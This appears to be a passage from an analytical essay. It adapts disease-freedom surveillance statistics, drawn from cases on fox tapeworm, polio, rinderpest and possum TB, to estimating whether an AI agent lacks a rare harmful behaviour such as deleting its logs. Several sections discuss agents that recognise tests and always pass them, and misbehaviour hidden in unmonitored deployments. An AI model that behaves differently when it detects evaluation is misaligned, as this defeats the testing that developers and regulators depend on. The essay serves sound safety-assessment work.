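Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of having the behaviour, and tests with a sensitivity of 0.8 find nothing. The probability of freedom is then 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.83. The developer then updates the agent, and the update has a 5% chance of introducing the behaviour if it was absent (the *probability of introduction*). The new prior probability that the agent has the behaviour is the 0.17 chance that it was already there plus the 0.83 × 0.05 chance that the update introduced it, or 0.21. If a second round of the same tests also finds nothing, the probability of freedom rises to (1 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21 × 0.8), or 0.95.

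A third round, after another such update, would bring it to 0.98, but after that the gains almost stop. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, showed that with a constant sensitivity and a constant probability of introduction (pIntro), the probability of freedom levels off at

(1 − pIntro / SSe) / (1 − pIntro)

For the agent, that value is 0.987. Watkins and colleagues studied Australia's polio surveillance, which relies on doctors reporting children with sudden paralysis. In any one month, the surveillance had about an 8% chance of detecting polio at a prevalence of one in 100,000 people. Starting from even odds, five years without a detection gave a 96.9% probability that Australia was free of polio. Ten years gave 97.8%, as did twenty.

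If introduction is more likely than detection, each period adds more doubt than a clean result removes, and the probability of freedom falls towards zero. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* shows how much the probability of freedom depends on the assumed probability of introduction. After 22 years of surveillance on Kangaroo Island, with a design prevalence of 1%, the probability that the koalas were free of the bacterium was 96.5% if the yearly probability of introduction was 1%, but 38.9% if it was 20%.

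The agent's 0.95 probability of freedom also depends on the two rounds missing the behaviour independently. Suppose instead that one in five agents with the behaviour recognises every test and always passes. The first round still has a sensitivity of 0.8, but the second can't catch any agent that the first missed. The probability of freedom then falls slightly, from 0.83 to 0.82, even though the agent passed the second round. This problem is likely when developers retest each version with the same methods.

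### From one version to the next

*Combining information from surveys of several species*, the fox tapeworm study described earlier, counts as an introduction both a new infection and an existing one that rises from below the design prevalence to above it. Similarly, retraining that raised a model's rate of deleting logs from one in a million to one in 1,000 would count as an introduction.

How much old evidence carries over depends on what changed. A new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) doesn't change the model's parameters, but it is part of every context, so an added line about saving disk space could affect log deletion in all of them. The developer can check this with relatively little effort by rerunning a sample of the old contexts with the new prompt. If the change is a new tool, the old runs provide no direct evidence about tasks that use it, but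 they remain useful for other tasks if having the tool available changes little.

Retraining can change any of a model's behaviours, and behaviour in real use did shift between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Retraining can also remove a behaviour, which the veterinary formula does not account for. If a developer trains a new model from scratch, its chance of having the behaviour may hardly depend on whether the old model had it. The old tests are then useful mainly as evidence about the developer's methods.

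Test sensitivity can also change, as it apparently did between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so a developer has to measure it again for each version.

Meletis and colleagues consider the probability of introduction almost impossible to estimate from data, because there are too few similar cases, and suggest treating it as a reasoned belief. Watkins and colleagues made two estimates for polio. Australia had detected one imported case in 30 years, which suggested a probability of about one in 360 a month. But most infections cause no symptoms, so the true number of imports might be 100 times higher, and perhaps only one import in 1,000 would lead to an established infection, which gave a second estimate of one in 3,600 a month. A developer whose last 12 updates had not introduced the behaviour could use a similar statistical method to estimate a probability of one in 14, or about 7%, per update,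 provided that somebody would have noticed if one had introduced it.

Such guesses can be too low. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, on a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, initially used annual probabilities of 1% and 5%. The disease then reappeared in Georgia in 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak, which suggests an annual probability nearer 12%.

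Small risks also add up. *African Swine Fever Re-Emerging in Estonia* assumed a 10% chance of introduction in each of 15 counties, which made at least one introduction in the country 79% likely. If a developer makes 50 minor updates in a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of introducing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 39%.

The prior probability that a new version has the behaviour can't be lower than the probability of introduction, however well the developer tested the old version. The table shows how sensitive the tests of each new version have to be to keep the probability of freedom at 95%. The last column assumes random runs and a perfect grader.

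| Probability of introduction per version | SSe needed for each version | Clean runs at P\* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 1,800 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 17,900 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 30,400 |

If an update has a 50% chance of introducing the behaviour, the old evidence saves no runs, since a developer starting from even odds would need about as many. If the developer stops testing and each update has a 5% chance of introducing the behaviour, the probability that the model lacks it falls from 95% to 57% after ten updates.

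An update meant to remove a dangerous behaviour needs particular care. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount. They see no way to be confident that a fix added no new fault other than running the software for a long time without a failure.

### Why testing alone cannot settle it

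A typical requirement for safety-critical software in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing could not show that software met this requirement, and that even combining testing with other kinds of evidence would not be enough. Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the frequent faults appear first. In one command and control system, a nearly 12-fold increase in total testing time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

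A long clean record does not solve the problem either, because what it implies depends on the prior. Someone with no opinion might consider every failure rate from zero to one equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If someone starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after 300,000 clean runs they should give only an even chance that the next 300,000 will be clean, and a 0.03% chance that a day with a billion replies will be. If they had instead started with a 50% belief that the rate was exactly zero, and spread the other 50% evenly over all rates, the same test results would put the chance of a clean day above 99.999%.

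That second figure is far too optimistic. The calculation treats every deletion rate as equally likely if the agent does delete its logs. Under that assumption, an agent that deletes its logs would almost certainly have done so during the tests. The worry is an agent that deletes them just rarely enough to pass.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, and that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible. Doubts about the test itself then matter more, such as whether the program that judges the results is correct. Likewise, a developer can run another million tests on a chatbot far more easily than it can establish that the model did not recognise them as tests.

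When the prior is uncertain, analysts usually set it at 50%, but this is not always neutral. The fox tapeworm study's prior of 50% was cautious for Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had never recorded the parasite. Nightingale and colleagues used a distribution centred on 50% for polio in Nigeria, but concede that this could be optimistic when the previous month had a case. They suggest considering the recent pattern of cases and asking experts. A developer whose last model deleted its logs would likewise need a good reason to use a 50% prior for the next one.

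### Taking the worst case

*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million", instead of a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Many complete priors fit such a statement, and the method reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them gives. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, is an early paper on the method.

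Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about one fatality per 92 million miles. The ordinary method needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If they are only 10% confident of that, the car needs 476 million miles.

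In the worst case, the car is either exactly 100 times safer than human drivers or barely less safe than they are, which makes an unsafe car as hard as possible to detect. The calculation therefore has the explicit gap that the veterinary formula lacks. For an agent with P\* at one in 10,000, it requires about 7,500 clean runs if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the rate is below one in a million, and about 52,000 if only 10% confident. No number of clean runs can support a claim below one in a million, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

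Zhao and colleagues also considered a new version of the car. The old version has driven 69 million clean miles, and the assessor has some confidence that the new one is no worse. The last column shows the equivalent results for the agent, whose old version has 7,500 clean runs.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles | Further clean runs for the agent |
|---|---|---|
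| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 2,100 |
| 80% | 170 million | 19,000 |

In the last row, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, even though the assessor is 80% confident that retraining did no harm. That confidence is a poor substitute for testing because it is weaker and less direct than the assessor's earlier belief that the old version was safe.

Old evidence can still count in part, however. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the practice of either counting it in full or discarding it. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous for a car than winter. A thousand winter scenarios driven safely then count for about as much as 120 driven safely in summer. The car does not change in this example, and they leave software updates to future work.

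The method can also give a lower bound on the probability that future runs will be clean. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that an agent never deletes its logs and has seen n clean runs. A formula from Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, gives at least a 97% chance that the next n/10 runs will be clean, however the other 50% of the prior is distributed. This lower bound falls to 83% for the next n runs and 52% for the next 100n.

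This supports releasing a system in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new aircraft type might have made only about 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights. The test flights can't support a claim about the type's whole lifetime, but they may support one about a small fleet for six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support a claim about a larger fleet. A developer could expand access to an agent in the same way, if its monitoring would catch a deletion.

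Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is the worst case for one claim may not be cautious for another, so an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each one. They also note that even slight dependence between runs can change the results considerably. The method takes the assessor's stated beliefs as given, so it can't protect against overconfidence.

### Whether to publish the prior

A developer can avoid arguments about priors by publishing only the surveillance sensitivity and letting readers supply their own priors. The published figure then doesn't depend on the developer's optimism about its model. A regulator who thinks the behaviour 90% likely and a customer who thinks it 10% likely can both use the same test results.

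*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that the creators of one method for calculating confidence in a safety case think the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them only for comparisons.

But readers who see "95%" without a prior are likely to take it as the probability of absence, which amounts to unknowingly assuming a prior of about 50%. The developer also often knows things that readers don't, such as how earlier versions behaved and what was in the training data. The sensitivity may depend on judgement as much as the prior does, especially judgement about whether the model recognises tests, and leaving out the prior doesn't change that.

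Kaur's reporting template gives the strength of the evidence and the prior odds separately, which is the best arrangement. A certificate should state the sensitivity first, then the probability that the behaviour is absent under several priors, with the developer's prior marked and explained. Readers can then see whether the conclusion holds only for the developer's prior.

### How much evidence is enough

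Whoever decides whether to release a model has to compare the consequences of a mistake with the cost of more testing, because neither a sensitivity nor a probability of freedom is enough to make that decision. Veterinary epidemiologists use the *expected cost of error*, which Meletis and colleagues define as the probability of missing an infection multiplied by the cost of its consequences. The best surveillance programme minimises the sum of this and the cost of surveillance.

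Suppose each run of an agent costs $5, P\* is one in 10,000, the prior is 50% and the grader is perfect. If missing the behaviour would cost $100 million, the combined cost of testing and expected losses from a miss is lowest at about 69,000 runs, which cost $345,000 and give a sensitivity of 99.9%. The usual sensitivity of 95% is the best choice only if a miss would cost about $2 million.

The developer may not bear the whole cost, though. If it paid only 2% of the $100 million, it would minimise its own costs by stopping at 95%. This would save it about $200,000 in testing but raise the expected harm from $50,000 to $2.5 million, nearly all of it to other people. A regulator should therefore base the requirement on the total harm. Meletis and colleagues warn that the consequences of an undetected infection are hard to predict, as are surely those of a new kind of AI failure.

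Kaur's release rule, introduced earlier, needs only L, the cost of an unsafe release relative to a needless delay. It comes from comparing the expected costs of releasing and delaying, which makes release better once the odds that the model is unsafe fall below 1/L. A clean result multiplies those odds by 1 − SSe if a safe model never shows the behaviour, so with prior odds of O the tests need a sensitivity of at least

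1 − 1 / (L × O)

With P\* at one in 10,000, this gives the following numbers of clean runs. They are about half as large as Kaur's, because Kaur compares the unsafe model with one that misbehaves half as often.

| Cost of an unsafe release relative to a needless delay | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 24,000 | 46,000 | 68,000 |
| 10,000 times | 70,000 | 92,000 | 114,000 |

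A hundredfold change in the cost ratio changes the number of runs needed by only 46,000, while a tenfold reduction in P\* makes every number in the table ten times larger. The choice of P\* therefore matters more than the cost ratio or the prior, as long as more runs can keep increasing the sensitivity.

If the agent may recognise every test, more clean runs cannot keep raising the probability of absence. With the scenario tree's 0.70 ceiling on the probability of detection and even prior odds, clean tests could justify a release only if an unsafe release would be at most 3.3 times as bad as a needless delay, however many runs the developer added.

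## How certificates of disease freedom have held up

Epidemiologists have been publishing probabilities of disease freedom for about twenty years, long enough to check some of them against later discoveries of infection. A single discovery doesn't always refute an estimate, because one in 20 countries with a 95% probability of freedom should be infected.

### A tapeworm in Swedish foxes

The fox tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis* lives in foxes and, as a larva, in rodents. In people, the larvae grow like a tumour in the liver, and over 90% of untreated patients die within ten years. Sweden, Finland and Norway wanted to keep requiring travellers to deworm their dogs and cats, so they needed to show that they did not already have the parasite. On 11 February 2011, *Combining information from surveys of several species to estimate the probability* reported a 99% probability that Sweden was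 free of the parasite at the end of 2009, and a 98% probability for both Finland and mainland Norway.

That same month, Swedish scientists identified the parasite in a fox that a hunter had shot in the south-west of the country. *Investigations and actions taken during 2011* (Wahlström, Lindberg and colleagues, 2012) describes the search that followed. Of 2,985 more foxes, three had the parasite. One came from the same place as the first fox, and the other two from places more than 200 km away. The authorities had been considering eradication but now gave up the idea.

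Three foxes in 2,985 is a prevalence of 0.1% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.29%). The February study used a design prevalence of 1% for foxes, so the finding doesn't contradict that study.

Nobody knows whether the tapeworm was already in Sweden in 2009. Wahlström and colleagues consider both a recent arrival, most probably in an illegally imported dog, and a long presence that limited surveillance had missed. A long presence is quite possible, even though Sweden tested 2,962 foxes from 2000 to 2009 without finding the tapeworm. If 0.1% of foxes had been infected, that many tests would all have come back negative about 5% of the time with a perfect test, and about 10% of the time with the test sensitivities the study assumed.

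The choice of 1% deserves more criticism than the arithmetic. For pigs and rodents, the researchers set the design prevalence at a tenth of the lowest rate in the literature, as a precaution. For foxes, they instead followed a suggestion from the European Food Safety Authority. They also calculated the result of applying the stricter rule to foxes, which gives a design prevalence of 0.05%.

| Design prevalence in foxes | Sweden | Mainland Norway | Finland |
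|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 54% | 35% | 98% |

Finland's figure stayed the same because it relied on rodents as well as foxes. Experienced biologists there had dissected nearly 20,000 voles and lemmings, paying special attention to the liver. Sweden's meat inspections covered almost 300,000 pigs and wild boar over the decade, but they added almost nothing to the result because an inspector had less than a 1% chance of recognising the parasite in an infected animal.

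The study's inputs also imply that the tapeworm had about a 14% chance each year of entering Sweden and establishing itself, which is hard to reconcile with ten years of absence. The researchers suggested that they might have overestimated the risk, or that the tapeworm might already be present below the design prevalence.

In Sweden, the parasite apparently established itself without reaching the design prevalence. A later review, *Parasites in the changing world*, puts the overall prevalence in Swedish foxes at 1% or less, although in some small areas more than half of the fox droppings contained eggs. It still lists Finland and mainland Norway as free of the parasite. Similarly, a developer might certify that an agent deletes logs in fewer than one in 100 runs, and customers might then find that it does so in one in 1,000. The certificate would be true, but most readers would have wrongly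 taken it to mean that the agent never deletes logs.

### Polio where nobody could look

Because so few polio infections cause paralysis, the virus can circulate for a long time before anybody reports a case.

Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, simulated polio outbreaks in a population of 200,000 to find out how long to wait after the last case of paralysis before declaring the virus gone. After two years without a paralysed child, the probability that silent infections continued could be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to be 95% certain that the virus had gone, and after five years the remaining risk was between 0.1% and 1%. The commission that certifies polio eradication used this work in its original criteria. Kew, Cochi and colleagues (2014), in *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3*, give the rule as at least three years without wild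 virus, under surveillance that meets a set standard. However, the simulation assumed that every paralysed child would be reported, as Nightingale and colleagues point out.

Nigeria seemed to have had its last case of wild polio in July 2014. Famulare (2015), in *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, argued that waiting three years without a case was longer than necessary there, because cases had become so infrequent that few infections could have remained. His model gave an 84% probability that the virus was gone by the end of March 2015. If it was not, the chance of a new case by the end of the year was 99% according to the paper's summary and 95% according to its results section. Later in 2015, the World Health Organization took Nigeria off its list of countries where polio was endemic.

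No case appeared in 2015. Then, in July and August 2016, the virus paralysed four children in Borno, a north-eastern state where the jihadist group Boko Haram controlled large areas. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that the closest known relative of these viruses was last seen in Borno in 2013. The virus had been spreading undetected in Borno for about three years, rather than returning from abroad. Forbi, Musa and colleagues (2023), in *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status*, trace the link to cases in 2011, which would make it about five years.

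Under Famulare's model, the probability of this outcome was between about one in 600 and one in 125. This is the 16% probability that the virus was still present multiplied by the 1% to 5% probability that it would then stay hidden until the end of 2015. A false assumption explains such an improbable outcome better than bad luck does.

The model assumed that the location of infected people did not matter, because surveillance would find cases anywhere in proportion to its sensitivity. But about half of Borno's settlements had been out of reach for two years, and no polio work took place in insurgent-held areas. The same paper correctly predicted that a strain descended from the live polio vaccine was still circulating. A new case of that strain appeared in May 2015, near the middle of the predicted range of dates. The infected child lived in the territory around the capital, Abuja, far from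 the insurgency.

People in the polio programme knew about the inaccessible areas. According to Forbi and colleagues, many believed that the people trapped there were too few and scattered to keep the virus circulating. Satellite images later suggested that about 468,800 children under five were trapped there in December 2016.

A blind spot limits what further surveillance can show, just as a model's ability to recognise every test limits what further testing can show. Suppose the prior probability of freedom is 50%, and there is an even chance that the virus, if present, survived only where nobody could look. Perfect surveillance everywhere else could then never raise the probability of freedom above 67%. For an AI model, the equivalent of Borno might be business customers' private systems, where the developer never sees the conversations.

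### What a better model would have estimated

Nightingale and colleagues applied the scenario tree described earlier to both of Nigeria's long periods without a case. They assumed that, if the virus persisted, it infected at least one child in 100,000 in at least one of the country's 774 districts. In a typical month between 2014 and 2016, surveillance had a 5% to 9% chance of detecting this. After 23 months without a case in the first period, the probability that Nigeria was free of the virus was 85%, with an uncertainty range of 77% to 90%. In the second period, from 2016 until official certification in August 2020, it reached 98%.

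They describe both results as consistent with what happened. That is true, but it is a weak test, because an estimate of 60% in 2016 would also have been consistent. They also knew the outcome when they chose their assumptions. With a design prevalence of one in 10,000, the method would have given Nigeria a probability of freedom above 95% by the middle of 2015. They cite this mismatch as support for the stricter figure, but an analyst working in 2015 could not have used that argument.

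Even the tree may have overestimated how well the surveillance worked. It judged each district's reporting of paralysis by comparing the number of reports with a target of two per 100,000 children a year. Most districts exceeded that target, often tenfold, while the virus was circulating in Borno. A district can reach a high rate through its accessible towns even if the villages beyond them report nothing. Nnadi and colleagues also found inconsistent reporting in some parts of Borno that health workers could easily reach. Sewage sampling added little, since on average only about 3% of a district's people lived within 5 km of an active sampling site. The number of tests a developer has run can mislead in a similar way, because it can be high while whole classes of context go untested.

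The certifiers of 2020 had better evidence and a longer period without detected cases. Vaccination teams had entered insecure areas with soldiers or armed civilian groups, and residents with mobile phones had reported paralysed children and guided the children's families to safe places for testing. By December 2017, the estimated number of young children trapped in fully inaccessible areas had fallen to 157,000. Forbi and colleagues also reconstructed which districts of Borno and the neighbouring state of Yobe had been inaccessible each year since 2010, checking local health staff's recollections against satellite images of abandoned settlements. This approach is sensible because it forces certifiers to estimate how many people live in areas they cannot observe.

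Nigeria's certificate has held, but a certified region can still import the virus. Kew and colleagues note that imported wild polio caused outbreaks in Europe in 2010 and in the Western Pacific in 2011, years after both regions had been certified. *Update on Wild Poliovirus Type 1 Outbreak* (Davlantes, Greene and colleagues, 2023) describes another in southeastern Africa in 2021 and 2022, soon after the African certification.

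### Why rinderpest was easier

Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and buffalo, once caused famines by killing herds. *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* credits its eradication to mass vaccination with a vaccine from the 1950s, alongside other public health measures. International authorities declared the disease eradicated in 2011, ten years after the last known outbreak, in Kenya, and nobody has reported a case since.

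Several of the assumptions that failed for the tapeworm and for polio held for rinderpest. It usually made cattle visibly ill, and it spread fast among unprotected animals, so it was unlikely to go on infecting only one animal in 1,000 for years. Animals that survived stopped carrying the virus but kept antibodies for life, so vets could also detect past infections that everyone had missed. Once a country stopped vaccinating, antibodies in an animal born afterwards meant that the virus was still circulating.

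Rinderpest persisted longest in the borderlands of Somalia and Kenya. The strain there caused only mild disease in cattle, so waiting for herders to report sick animals was not enough. Rinderpest still had properties that made its absence easier to certify, and a model's rare misbehaviour has none of them.

### Possums in New Zealand

A single national certificate is either right or wrong, so the outcome is little evidence of whether a probability of 95% was accurate. New Zealand is a better test because it certifies its countryside area by area. Bovine tuberculosis (TB) spread there from cattle to brushtail possums, which now infect cattle. The authorities kill possums until too few remain to sustain the disease, then have to decide when to stop.

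*Roll-Back Eradication of Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) From Wildlife in New Zealand* (Nugent, Gormley and colleagues, 2018) explains how managers decide whether an area is free of TB. They divide the affected land into about 700 zones, typically of 10,000 to 15,000 hectares. For each zone, a computer model applies the control measures of past years and simulates individual possums being born, moving about, infecting one another and dying. Managers run the model at least 100 times, and the share of runs in which TB dies out becomes the prior probability that the zone is free of it.

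After decades of control, TB often dies out in every run of the model, which would make the prior 100%. The managers do not trust the model enough to use that figure. For example, it once used a survival time of about a year for infected possums, and later evidence suggested a much shorter time. The managers cap the prior at 90% but require 95% before they stop, so that no zone can pass without field evidence.

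They also set the design prevalence far lower than the Swedish study did, in principle at a single infected possum. Raising the probability of freedom from TB from 90% to 95% would then require testing 53% of the zone's possums, even with a perfect test. In practice they use two infected possums, on the grounds that TB is likely to die out by itself in such a thin population, and this reduces the share to be tested to about 31%. Trapping that many is expensive, so the calculation also counts empty traps as evidence that no infected possum lives nearby. Wild pigs provide evidence too, because they roam widely and easily catch TB from possums.

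Between 2011 and 2018, the authorities declared 174 zones free, covering 2.05 million hectares, and TB had not re-emerged in the wildlife of any of them. If each zone had exactly a 95% probability of freedom, about nine should still have had TB. With no failures in 174 zones, the failure rate is below 1.7% with 95% confidence. This assumes that any failure would have been noticed by then, which is doubtful for the zones declared free most recently. In other zones, the last infected possum may have died without infecting another. Even so, the record suggests that the estimates were cautious.

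Latham and Nugent (2016), in *Evaluating assessments of TB freedom in possums*, tested the managers' own judgements of how likely each zone was to be free of TB. The 496 surveys found three infected possums, but should have found about 58 to 67 if these judgements and the estimated sensitivity of the surveys were both right.

Either the managers were too pessimistic, or the surveys were much less sensitive than estimated. If the first is true, New Zealand is wasting money on possums that are already healthy. If the second is true, the official probabilities of freedom are too high, and the sensitivity would have to be overstated about 20-fold to account for the whole gap. Latham and Nugent favour the first explanation, because field comparisons had shown no significant bias in the sensitivity estimates. Without those comparisons, three infected possums would have been as hard to interpret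 as a low failure count from an unchecked AI grader.

*What we know about TB in East Taupō*, by OSPRI, the agency that runs the programme, reports that tests found an infected herd in 2023 in a district that people had considered free of TB for years. In July 2024, a wild pig there tested positive, which pointed to infected possums. OSPRI does not say whether people considered the district free because of the possum model, so this may not count as the model's first failure. Genome sequencing linked the strain to recent infections in neighbouring Hawke's Bay, which suggests that TB had spread into the district rather than survived there unnoticed.

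The programme is designed to cope with such surprises. OSPRI's *TBfree Proof of freedom from bovine TB* explains that livestock testing continues after an area is declared free, and that each area has a plan in case TB returns. Sweden discovered its tapeworm because it kept testing foxes after the years covered by its estimate. A developer who stopped looking for log deletions once an agent was certified would be much less likely to learn that the certificate was wrong.
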